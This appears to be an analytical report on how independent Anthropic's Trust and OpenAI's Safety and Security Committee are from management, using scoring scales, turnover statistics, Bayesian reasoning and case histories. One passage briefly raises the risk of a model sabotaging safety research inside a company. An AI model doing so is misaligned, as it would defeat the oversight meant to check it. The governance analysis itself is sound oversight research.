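| 2. Term | 0.5: one year, renewed by fellow trustees | 0 to 0.5: not published |
| 3. Removal | 0 to 1: depends on a clause in the trust agreement | 0 to 1: not published |
| 4. Outside interests and later employment | 0.5 to 1: no financial stake | 0 to 1: policy not published |
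| 5. Power over releases | 0.5: can replace most of the directors | 0.5 to 1: can halt a release |
| 6. Right to information | 0.5 to 1: specified notices and reports | 0.5 to 1: what the company's board receives |
| 7. Own staff and budget | 0 to 1: unclear | 0.5 to 1: the company must supply resources |
| 8. Amendment | 0 to 0.5: depends on the employees' vote | 0.5: notice to California |
| 9. Enforcement | 0.5: trustees and very large investors | 1: a public authority |
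| **Plain average** | 0.33 to 0.72 | 0.39 to 0.83 |
| **Total capped by weakest essential item** | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |

The trustees and the SSC receive equal scores for appointment, although their members are chosen in very different ways. Trustees choose their own successors but must consult the company first, whereas the SSC's members are appointed by a board made up mostly of the company's directors. Because the scale has only three anchors, both arrangements are scored as giving management a share in appointments.

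The SSC and the Trust also suit different kinds of dispute. If managers want to release a dangerous model next week, the SSC can refuse, while the trustees would have to persuade the directors or start replacing them. The Trust looks better protected against managers who spend several years seeking more accommodating overseers, provided the company can't dismiss trustees. Those managers would have to win over the trustees, whereas at OpenAI winning over six directors outside the committee might be enough.

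The unweighted averages don't establish whether the SSC or the Trust scores higher. The low and high ends of the SSC's range are each above the corresponding ends of the Trust's, but depending on the unresolved clauses, the SSC's average could be anywhere from 0.33 below the Trust's to 0.50 above it. Enforcement is the only item on which the SSC certainly scores higher. If the other eight items were weighted equally, enforcement would need about 47% of the total weight for the SSC to average higher however those clauses are resolved, and hardly anyone would give it that much.

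The SSC loses this slight advantage if the company's board counts as a principal. Its score for appointment then falls to 0, because a principal's members hold most of the votes on it. Its scores for staff and budget can't exceed 0.5, because those same directors decide what the SSC needs. The SSC's average becomes 0.33 to 0.72, the same range as the Trust's.

The capped totals also can't be used to rank the bodies, since both range from 0 to 0.50, but they depend more on how one treats the overlap. Suppose the Foundation's board can remove SSC members by an ordinary vote. Under the narrow definition of a principal, Altman would need others to agree, so removal would score 0.5 and the capped total would be between 0.44 and 0.50. If the company's board counts as a principal, it could dismiss the committee at will, and the capped total would be 0.

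## Appointments, departures and later jobs at the two bodies

Nine people have served as trustees of Anthropic's Trust since September 2023. Five have left, one of them straight into an executive job at Anthropic. Nobody is known to have left OpenAI's SSC since it took its present form in September 2024. Like the charters, these records can't establish which body is more independent. Few people have left, and they did so for very different reasons, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

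### Who has served

The dates below are mostly those of announcements. The founding trustees' service starts on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic announced the Trust.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | September 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led | Stayed at RAND |
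| Paul Christiano | September 2023 | April 2024 | A government job | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term | Stayed head of the charity Evidence Action |
| Zachary Robinson | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term | Stayed head of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | September 2023 | In office | | |
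| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | In office | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 21 January 2026 | 4 August 2026 | A job at Anthropic | Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
| Ben Bernanke | 9 July 2026 | In office | | |
| Christopher Stubbs | 21 October 2026 | In office | | |

The Trust has five seats but has not had five members since Matheny left. It had three members from April 2024 to June 2025, and again for most of the period between January and October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two open seats, so one is still empty unless the trustees have filled it since. On average, each seat has been empty for about 30% of the Trust's existence.

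The SSC's list is longer because it began as a committee of nine, most of them employees.

| SSC member | Joined | Left | Circumstances and next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | In office | |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | In office | |
| Zico Kolter (chair since September 2024) | August 2024 | In office | |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | In office | |
| John Schulman | May 2024 | August 2024 | Left OpenAI to work at Anthropic |
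| Sam Altman | May 2024 | September 2024 | Committee reorganised; stayed chief executive |
| Bret Taylor | May 2024 | September 2024 | Committee reorganised; stayed chair of the board |
| Matt Knight, Aleksander Madry, Jakub Pachocki, Lilian Weng | May 2024 | September 2024 | Committee reorganised; stayed at OpenAI, which Weng left that November |

### Turnover per seat-year

The Trust's five seats amount to 16.1 seat-years over the 3.21 years from 19 September 2023 to 5 December 2026. Five departures in that period give a turnover rate of 5/16.1 = 0.31 departures per seat per year.

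If departures come at random, an exact Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit this count of five. At the lower limit, five or more departures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, five or fewer would. The limits are 1.62 and 11.67 expected departures over 16.1 seat-years, or 0.10 and 0.73 per seat-year.

| | Departures | Seat-years | Rate | 95% interval |
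|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, all five seats | 5 | 16.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.73 |
| Trust, filled seats only | 5 | 11.3 | 0.44 | 0.14 to 1.04 |
| Trust, departures within a year of joining | 3 | 16.1 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.55 |
| SSC since September 2024 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.41 |
| SSC since May 2024 | 7 | 12.1 | 0.58 | 0.23 to 1.19 |

Leaving out empty seats raises the Trust's turnover rate by almost half. Excluding them is reasonable, since nobody can resign from an empty seat, but it would make a body that is slow to replace people look worse, regardless of why they left.

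The SSC looks more stable than the Trust if departures are counted from September 2024. But if both bodies had the same underlying departure rate, there would still be about an 11% chance that all five departures happened at the Trust. The real uncertainty is larger because departures are not independent, as when Bahl and Robinson left together.

If the count starts in May 2024 instead, the SSC has the higher rate. Six of its seven departures happened when OpenAI removed the chief executive, four employees and the board's chair from the committee. Removing managers from an oversight body makes it more independent of management, but anyone relying on the raw turnover rate would count this as instability.

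Something similar may be true of the Trust. Four of the five people who left were founding trustees, whom Anthropic had chosen. Each was either replaced by someone the trustees picked or not replaced at all. Of the four current trustees, Anthropic chose only Shah.

### Why the central bank threshold does not apply

The Trust's rate of 0.31 is above the threshold of 0.20 to 0.25 at which Cukierman and colleagues thought a central bank's independence was in serious doubt. But that threshold reflects electoral cycles and governors' terms of several years, while trustees have one-year terms. If every trustee left on schedule after one term, the rate would be 1.0. For the rate to be 0.25, the average trustee would have to serve four terms.

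Trustees also serve part-time. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. People with demanding jobs elsewhere lose little by giving up the seat, and those jobs create conflicts of interest that a full-time governor would not have, as Matheny's departure shows.

There is also no obvious replacement for the electoral cycle. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive since before the Trust existed, so every trustee has served for less time than he has. Under a rule that compared tenures, the Trust would count as dependent on management regardless of what the trustees did.

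High turnover can still weaken the Trust in practice. Only Shah and Fontaine have served a full year, and Bernanke and Stubbs joined less than five months ago. New trustees know less about the company than its managers do, and have had less time to learn which employees will speak frankly to them.

### Early departures

Matheny left after about three months, Christiano after seven, and Cuéllar after six and a half. All three left before the end of a one-year term, which would count as irregular turnover at a central bank. Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic pushed any of them out. Matheny and Christiano gave specific reasons that an outsider can check against what they did next, and in both cases the two match. Their departures look like the routine or personal ones that Bolhuis and colleagues distinguished from political departures.

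Bahl's and Robinson's departures are harder to classify. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that they had concluded their terms, but 28 months is not a whole number of one-year terms. Their terms may not have started on the day their appointments were announced, or they may have stayed until Cuéllar was ready to join. Anthropic did not explain why they left together with only one new trustee to replace them.

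Both departing trustees praised the company's leaders. Robinson was grateful that Anthropic "remains in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Their praise is evidence against a bitter dispute, though people rarely complain in an announcement that the company publishes. It is consistent with the trustees having found little to object to, but also with the company having had no reason to want less sympathetic trustees.

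### The new trustees' ties to the company

None of the four trustees who joined after the founding came from a job at Anthropic, so all four pass the simplest test of independence, which is whether the appointee's previous job was with the principal. They hold no equity, and Anthropic says they receive pay only for their time and service, although whoever sets that pay has some influence.

Stubbs has a weaker tie to Anthropic. As the adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped secure its members' access to Claude and other models, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. He gave up that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, but he still sits on the faculty's committee on generative AI. This is mainly a possible conflict of interest for Harvard, which buys Anthropic's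 products. Representing a customer doesn't make Stubbs dependent on Anthropic for a living, even if he likes its products.

The Harvard Crimson also notes that Cuéllar belongs to the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body. A test based on social ties, like the one Hwang and Kim used for company boards, might therefore link Stubbs to Cuéllar, who is now an Anthropic executive. The link could easily be a coincidence, because senior people in law, science and government often share a university. This kind of evidence is weak when there are only four appointments to examine.

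No AI safety researcher has served on Anthropic's Trust since Christiano left in April 2024, although the company's original announcement listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. The current trustees' fields are global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who can't assess a safety test themselves have to rely on someone else's assessment, which will often be the company's.

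### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he joined the Trust in January 2026. Anthropic said at the time that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 4 August the company instead named him its first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin (2026) in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.

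As a trustee, Cuéllar could vote to replace most of the directors who supervise Amodei, for whom he now works. The prospect of such a job could make a trustee reluctant to annoy management. This matters even if Cuéllar never thought about it, because the other trustees now know that the move is possible. His new job would also normally come with shares, which trustees may not hold.

Since Cuéllar had planned to go to Stanford, he probably discussed the Anthropic job while he was still a trustee. It isn't public when those discussions began, or whether he stepped back from the Trust's work during them. The Trust announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, less than four weeks before Cuéllar's move, so he may have helped choose a trustee while the company was considering him for a job.

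There is also a good innocent explanation, which is that Anthropic badly needed someone who could deal with governments. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted its technology, and the Trump administration temporarily stopped it from selling its best models to foreigners. Cuéllar had served in the Obama White House and on California's supreme court, and had co-led a study that influenced SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Anthropic might have wanted to hire him for this role even if he had never been a trustee.

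He also left the Trust when he took the job, and the company announced both. That is much better than a trustee staying in office while hoping for an offer. There is no public sign that he went easy on management during his six and a half months as a trustee. In that period the Trust elected at least one new director, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who had his own career and no evident need of Anthropic's approval.

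The case is therefore good evidence of a gap in the Trust's protections, though it does little to show that Cuéllar was compliant. On the nine-item scale, the Trust scores between 0.5 and 1 for outside interests and later employment, depending on whether trustees must wait a year before working for Anthropic. If such a rule existed in August, it did not stop Cuéllar from moving to the company at once. Unless Anthropic added one before it published the trust agreement in October, the score for this item is 0.5, and the top of the Trust's overall range falls from 0.72 to 0.67.

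One of the five former trustees has so far taken a job with the company. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 0.5% to 72%. A second such move would be much more worrying than the first, especially if the trustee lacked a specialist skill the company obviously needed.

### From the Trust to OpenAI's committee

Christiano is the only person to have served on both bodies. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Trust for seven months before leaving for the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He joined the SSC in September 2026.

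His old job at OpenAI would not disqualify him under the New York Stock Exchange's test, which covers only the previous three years. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The foundation has an interest in describing him that way, but his career gives the description some support, because he has left roles at both companies before and has other work to return to.

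Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, which tests new models for the US government. In that role he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. The recusals protect the government's work from his connection with OpenAI, and protect OpenAI's rivals from being evaluated by a member of its SSC. They don't restrict his work on the SSC or address the pressure he could face from the government if it wanted something from OpenAI while he worked for both.

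Few people have the knowledge to oversee a frontier AI developer, and many of them have worked for one. If both companies avoided appointing anyone who had worked in the industry or might later, their overseers might not be able to understand the evidence. A waiting period before later employment would reduce the worst incentive, which is to favor a possible future employer, without shrinking the pool of candidates as much.

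### Director seats the Trust left empty

The Trust's main power is to elect directors, so its use of that power is a sign of how active it is. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. The number of directors the Trust could elect grew in steps. Under the timetable Anthropic described in 2024, it could have elected three of the five directors from November 2024, but it had chosen only one by then.

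The Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in the first half of 2026. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February, giving the Trust three of the six directors. Narasimhan's appointment that spring made it four of seven, and Anthropic announced the majority. If the 2024 timetable held, the Trust could have reached a majority 15 to 18 months earlier.

The Trust's directors held their majority on the board for less than four months. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, who found his seat still empty on 7 October. Until the trustees replaced him, Dario Amodei could break most ties. In its prospectus later that month, Anthropic described the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which is true even when one of their seats is empty because it refers to the number of seats.

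Long vacancies suggest passivity or a lack of capacity in the Trust more than outright control by the company. A submissive Trust might leave seats empty because management was comfortable with the existing board, but if management controlled the Trust, it would have little to fear from filling them, because it could get friendly directors. The Trust was also short of members for much of the delay. Its three part-time trustees had to find two new trustees as well as directors who understood the business, had no conflict with it and were willing to serve.

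Caution could also partly explain the vacancy, since an unsuitable director might do more harm than an empty seat, and the trustees could in principle fill the seat quickly if a dispute arose. Still, the vacancy favoured the chief executive while it lasted. If a dispute had arisen in the summer of 2026, the Trust would have had to find a director before its appointees could outvote him, at a time when it was also replacing Cuéllar.

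### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Neither body has yet lost members after an open conflict with management, but the board that came before the SSC did. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit (D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever) removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

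The crisis can be scored for political vulnerability by treating the chief executive as the government. OpenAI then had one change of government, if Altman's removal and return count as a single event. Directors left within days, inside the measure's six-month window, so the score is 1 out of 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 1 because a single event is little evidence. Three of the four directors who voted against Altman lost their seats.

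How the directors left matters more here than the statistics. They gave up their seats as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, although they had no legal obligation to do so. Under the nonprofit's rules, neither Altman nor Microsoft could dismiss them. A legal index would have scored the directors highly on protection from removal, but the employees' threat to leave was enough to stop the board from using its power.

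The directors were not completely defeated, since Altman initially returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. He regained his seat in March 2024, after the investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal. Many employees thought the board had acted badly and explained itself poorly, so their revolt was not necessarily against oversight itself.

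The SSC did not exist until six months later, and OpenAI's promises to California now protect its powers. But a committee member considering a halt would remember what happened to the board in 2023. D'Angelo was on the board at the time, and the pressure that defeated it came from employees and investors, whom the agreement with California doesn't bind. OpenAI has kept the same chief executive since the SSC began, and so has Anthropic since the Trust began, so neither body has a political vulnerability score of its own.

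### Turnover among the companies' safety officers

The closest match to a central bank governor is the person responsible for managing catastrophic risk at each company, rather than a trustee or committee member. These officers are part of management, so their departures are weak evidence of whether the Trust or the SSC is independent. The departures do affect who supplies the two bodies with information.

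OpenAI's head of preparedness leads its testing for dangerous capabilities. Madry took the job in October 2023, and the company moved him to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and had left the role by April 2025. OpenAI then had no permanent head until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Two departures in 2.3 years is a rate of about 0.9 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.1. The long gap is a worse sign than the rate, because OpenAI released several major models during it.

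At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Sam McCandlish held the post from 2023 until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. If Kaplan has held it since, there has been one departure in about 3.2 years, a rate of 0.3 a year (interval 0.01 to 1.7). The two companies' intervals overlap almost entirely.

Anthropic's lower turnover rate is also what one would expect when the officer has close ties to the principal. McCandlish and Kaplan are both co-founders and belong to the group that now controls 50.1% of the general vote. Kaplan is hard to dismiss, which would protect him in a dispute with the chief executive, but he also has a large financial stake in the company whose models he assesses. OpenAI's heads of preparedness have had less power of their own and have been easier to move. An outsider can't tell from turnover rates which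 of these officers would be more willing to delay a release.

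## Decisions, delays and disagreements as evidence

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's SSC, has testified that the committee formally requested two delays. There is no public record of the Trust delaying or stopping anything at Anthropic. This difference is only weak evidence that the SSC is more independent, because most of what both bodies do is confidential and Anthropic's trustees seldom have to approve a release.

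### What a year without a veto reveals

A body that never objects may be captured, meaning that its members do what management wants, but its members may also have been persuaded, or management may fear its objections. An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a year without objections should change their view. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, and a "delay" includes an outright veto.

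| Chance in one year | Independent body | Captured body |
|---|---|---|
| Management proposes a launch that is too risky | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The body then delays it | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Outsiders learn of the delay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **All three happen** | 0.06 | 0.0075 |

The first row is lower for the independent body because managers who expect a refusal prepare better or don't ask. Suppose an observer first thinks the body is equally likely to be independent or captured. A year without a known delay has a probability of 0.94 if the body is independent and 0.9925 if it is captured. The observer's probability that the body is independent therefore falls from 50% to 0.94/(0.94 + 0.9925) = 48.6%. After five such years it is 43%.

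One known delay has a much larger effect. It raises the probability of independence from 50% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.0075) = 89%, and it would take about 38 quiet years to bring it back down to 50%. Even if the rate of known delays at independent bodies were doubled to 12% a year, one quiet year would only lower the probability from 50% to 47%.

The 89% figure assumes that the delay hurt the developer too much to have been staged. If captured bodies and their managers also staged a harmless delay in 4% of years, the chance of a known delay at a captured body would rise to 0.0475. Seeing a delay would raise the probability of independence only to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.0475) = 56%.

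Fear and good preparation make silence even less informative. If managers proposed an overly risky launch to an independent body in only 5% of years, outsiders would learn of a delay there in 1% of years, almost as rarely as at a captured body. A year without a known delay would then be practically no evidence of whether a body is independent.

### The Trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy

The trustees have been most involved with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board may change only after consulting them. The changelog in the July 2026 version lists eight revisions since September 2023. If Anthropic consulted the trustees each time, they had eight chances to object, but there is no public record that they did.

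Some of the revisions were controversial. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the company's promises to delay now depend on what competitors do. In May the company narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

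All five revisions in 2026 took effect while the Trust had only three members, none of them an AI safety researcher. Captured trustees would have allowed the changes, but so would independent trustees who found the company's reasons convincing or lacked the time and expertise to challenge them.

One revision, announced on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), gave the trustees more power. Since 29 April 2026, they have been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. They must also approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. If the trustees demanded these changes, they won a concession from management, but the changelog doesn't record who proposed them.

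The trustees did not request a review of the next Risk Report, which Anthropic published in August. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought they should request one next time at the latest. They had good reasons to ask, since Anthropic disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards and redacted one incident from the public version. A reviewer would have seen almost everything, including the redacted parts, and could have published criticism. But Cuéllar had left the Trust ten days before the report came out, and Bernanke had joined only five weeks before it. The remaining trustees may also have learned enough from their briefings.

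The review of the previous report shows what such a request could achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received non-public material from Anthropic and examined the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report similarly.

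A company that controlled its reviewers would probably have avoided this open disagreement, so it is evidence of METR's independence, but it is only indirectly relevant to the Trust. METR published its account on 8 May, nine days after the trustees gained their power over reviews, so the work had probably begun without them. The reviewers the trustees approve from now on will be better evidence of the Trust's independence.

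The trustees also receive reports later than they used to. Until the 2026 rewrite, they received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it. Under the July policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report before sharing it with the trustees. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so a model can also be released between reports. An objection from the trustees would often come too late to delay a release.

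The exception is that the trustees must approve a Risk Report that relies on a comparison with rivals' models. There is no public record of them giving or refusing this approval. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary of the February version by the research organisation GovAI, describes the approval as necessary when a decision is "partly based" on this comparison. The July text requires it only when the comparison "plays a major role".

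### Models that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities and said a limited set of partners would use the model for defensive cybersecurity. In August the company disclosed a still more capable system, Model 2, which it intended to use only internally (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

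An independent safety body might insist on holding back a product, but under the policy, management normally makes that decision. Kahn reports that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially on AI's risks, so they may have recommended caution in either case. Their advice would be evidence of influence only if management had otherwise wanted a general release.

Companies also have commercial reasons to hold a model back. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". A company whose model is ahead of its competitors' loses little by waiting, and the attention may help it later. Mowshowitz thought that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, or might simply be specialised for Anthropic's own work.

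Neither decision stopped the company from using the models itself. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described heavy internal use for coding and generating data. If the main danger is that a model sabotages safety research inside the company, withholding the model from customers does not remove that danger.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that Anthropic broke its own policy when it launched Mythos. The policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered. Whether Anthropic broke it depends partly on whether a limited launch counts as public deployment. If the post is right, an active Trust should have noticed, though the trustees may have complained privately.

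### What the SSC is known to have done

When OpenAI made the SSC independent in September 2024, it said that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four days earlier, so the review took place before the committee was reorganised. The review is therefore better evidence of a review process at OpenAI than of the present committee's independence.

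Kolter told O'Brien in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so. A power to request delays is weaker than the one in OpenAI's agreement with California, which lets the committee require a halt. Kolter may have been speaking loosely or politely. But if the committee only asks and managers decide, it has less power in practice than the agreement gives it.

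Kolter's later testimony about the two delays is the best evidence available about either body. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, and a company can't choose what the other side's lawyers ask. Kolter still has an interest in showing that his committee is active, and a request for a delay only leads to one if the company waits.

Under the assumptions above, and starting again from 50%, the probability that the SSC is independent would rise to 98% after two costly, unrelated delays. It would rise to only 61% if both were delays that a captured committee could easily stage. To tell which figure applies, an observer would need to know how long OpenAI waited, what it lost, and whether managers had already expected to miss the launch date.

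The testimony also shows why silence is weak evidence. If either request came before November 2025, anyone who took Kolter's refusal to comment as a sign that the committee was inactive was wrong.

A visible delay may have nothing to do with the SSC. In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone the release of an open-weight model because it needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released the model less than a month later. Altman did not mention the SSC in his announcement, so we can't tell from it whether the committee asked for the tests, agreed to them, or heard about them afterwards.

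### The GPT-4 test that bypassed a safety board

The clearest known case of a company ignoring an internal safety body involves Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve the release of their most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

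OpenAI's own directors also found out about the test by accident. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence, she found approval for only one.

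The joint board was an arrangement between two companies that both wanted to release the models, so it was never independent in the way the SSC is meant to be. But the same thing could happen to a more independent body. The test led to no veto, resignation or charter change, so it would not have shown up in a legal index, a turnover rate or a count of vetoes. It came to light only because employees talked and a director asked for documents instead of accepting a summary.

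The case also shows that small tests matter, because a company may honestly regard a trial with a few users as part of development while a safety body regards it as the first release.

### Which signs are hardest to fake

Evidence of independence is stronger when a captured body would find it harder to produce. The table ranks six signs on this basis, starting with the hardest. The order is a judgment, and a particular case could easily rank higher or lower.

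| Sign | Who could observe it | How a company could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A delay that loses revenue | Customers and investors, if they knew the launch date; otherwise employees | Announce a date it never expected to meet, then credit the safety body |
| 2. A recorded override | The body, senior employees, auditors and courts | Record and override an objection to something trivial |
| 3. A dismissed director | Everyone, if the company is listed | Describe a convenient departure as a dismissal |
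| 4. Access to raw test results | The body and its advisers; later, auditors | Send the files too late, or leave out the worst tests |
| 5. Outside counsel | The body, the law firm and whoever pays | Recommend a firm that hopes for more work from the company |
| 6. Public commentary | Everyone | Draft it for the body, or invite criticism of problems it is already fixing |

A delay is convincing evidence of independence only to the extent that it loses the company money. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week. A four-week delay costs $200 million in sales if customers spend that month's money with a rival, but almost nothing if they wait and buy the same amount later. Investors in a listed company could compare the delay with its sales forecasts, so this is one way Anthropic's listing may make the Trust easier to assess.

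An override is good evidence that a body was willing to object, because few managers would want a record of themselves ignoring a serious safety warning. It is also evidence that the body lost, so a committee with several overrides on record may be independent but weak. You can't tell from the number alone whether the committee was brave or management was reckless. Sharma wants boards to decide in advance what happens to someone who bypasses a safeguard, starting with a prompt report to the responsible committee.

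Of the safety bodies, only the Trust can dismiss a director of its own company for refusing to stop a launch. The OpenAI Foundation can do so at OpenAI, but the SSC can't do it alone. A dismissal would be public and hard to reverse, and would make the next director harder to recruit. The choice of replacement matters as much as the dismissal, because replacing one compliant director with another would change nothing.

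Access to raw results is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic shares its Risk Reports and internal feedback on them with the trustees, but the reports already contain the company's interpretation of its tests. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted version. If trustees received less than those employees, someone would probably notice, but employees can't easily tell whether trustees had the time and skill to use what they received.

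A safety body with its own lawyers can find out what its charter allows without asking the company's lawyers, which matters most in a dispute. But a letter of engagement costs little, and a company that expected no trouble could pay for one to improve its image. The letter would be stronger evidence of independence if the body had chosen the firm itself and the firm did no other work for the company.

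Commentary is the easiest sign of independence to produce, because trustees can praise a company without giving anything up. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets aside about two pages at the end for the trustees' commentary, after the company's assessment of its own progress. Praise there would be weak evidence, since a Trust controlled by the company would offer it just as a satisfied, independent one would. Specific criticism would be stronger evidence, especially if the trustees named a problem the company had not already admitted. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, so outsiders will be able to check whether the company acts on the trustees' complaints.

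### What outside auditors could add

Nearly all the best evidence of whether a safety body is independent is in records that outsiders can't see, so auditors could be a valuable source. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

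An auditor with access to minutes and launch records could answer several questions that neither charters nor departures can:

- How many launches did the body review, and did any go ahead without it?
- How many days before each decision did its members receive the test results?
- How often did it impose conditions, and did the company meet them before the release?
- How often did it side with the company's safety staff when they disagreed with management?

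If developers published even the number of delays, a lack of reported delays would be stronger evidence against independence. Under the earlier assumptions, if outsiders learned of every delay, five years without one would reduce the probability of independence from 50% to 23%, instead of to 43%. But if managers proposed a risky launch to an independent body in only 5% of years, the probability would still be 49%. An auditor would have to look at plans that managers changed or dropped before the body's members saw them to recognise a body that managers fear. Early drafts and internal messages would show whether managers expected a refusal.

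Auditors can also miss a decision that bypassed the safety body. Suppose a company makes 40 release decisions in a year, one of them without the safety body's review. An auditor who checks ten decisions at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If three decisions skipped review, the chance of finding at least one is 59%. Comparing the full list of releases with the list of reviews would be better, but a small trial like the one in India might not be on either list.

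The internal safety teams will be less independent than the auditors, because their members will work for the company. They could still create useful evidence by putting their recommendations in writing before each launch. Whom they report to matters too. In O'Brien's article, the OpenAI critic Nathan Calvin was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. A safety team could partly serve as such staff if the SSC or the Trust could direct it and protect its members from dismissal, but not if it reported only to the chief executive.

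The companies' agreement with the White House is voluntary, and companies that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones. Illinois will legally require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company could not simply drop such an audit after a bad result, and several years of reports would show whether problems recur.

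The scope of the audits will determine how much they reveal about the two bodies. Anthropic already promises that a third party will review, about once a year, whether it follows the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reviewer could confirm that the company briefed and consulted the trustees, but the review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good. An auditor who checked OpenAI only against its published release policy might miss the SSC's power to require mitigations, which that policy left out as of September 2026. The auditor would also need to read the contract between the Foundation and the company.
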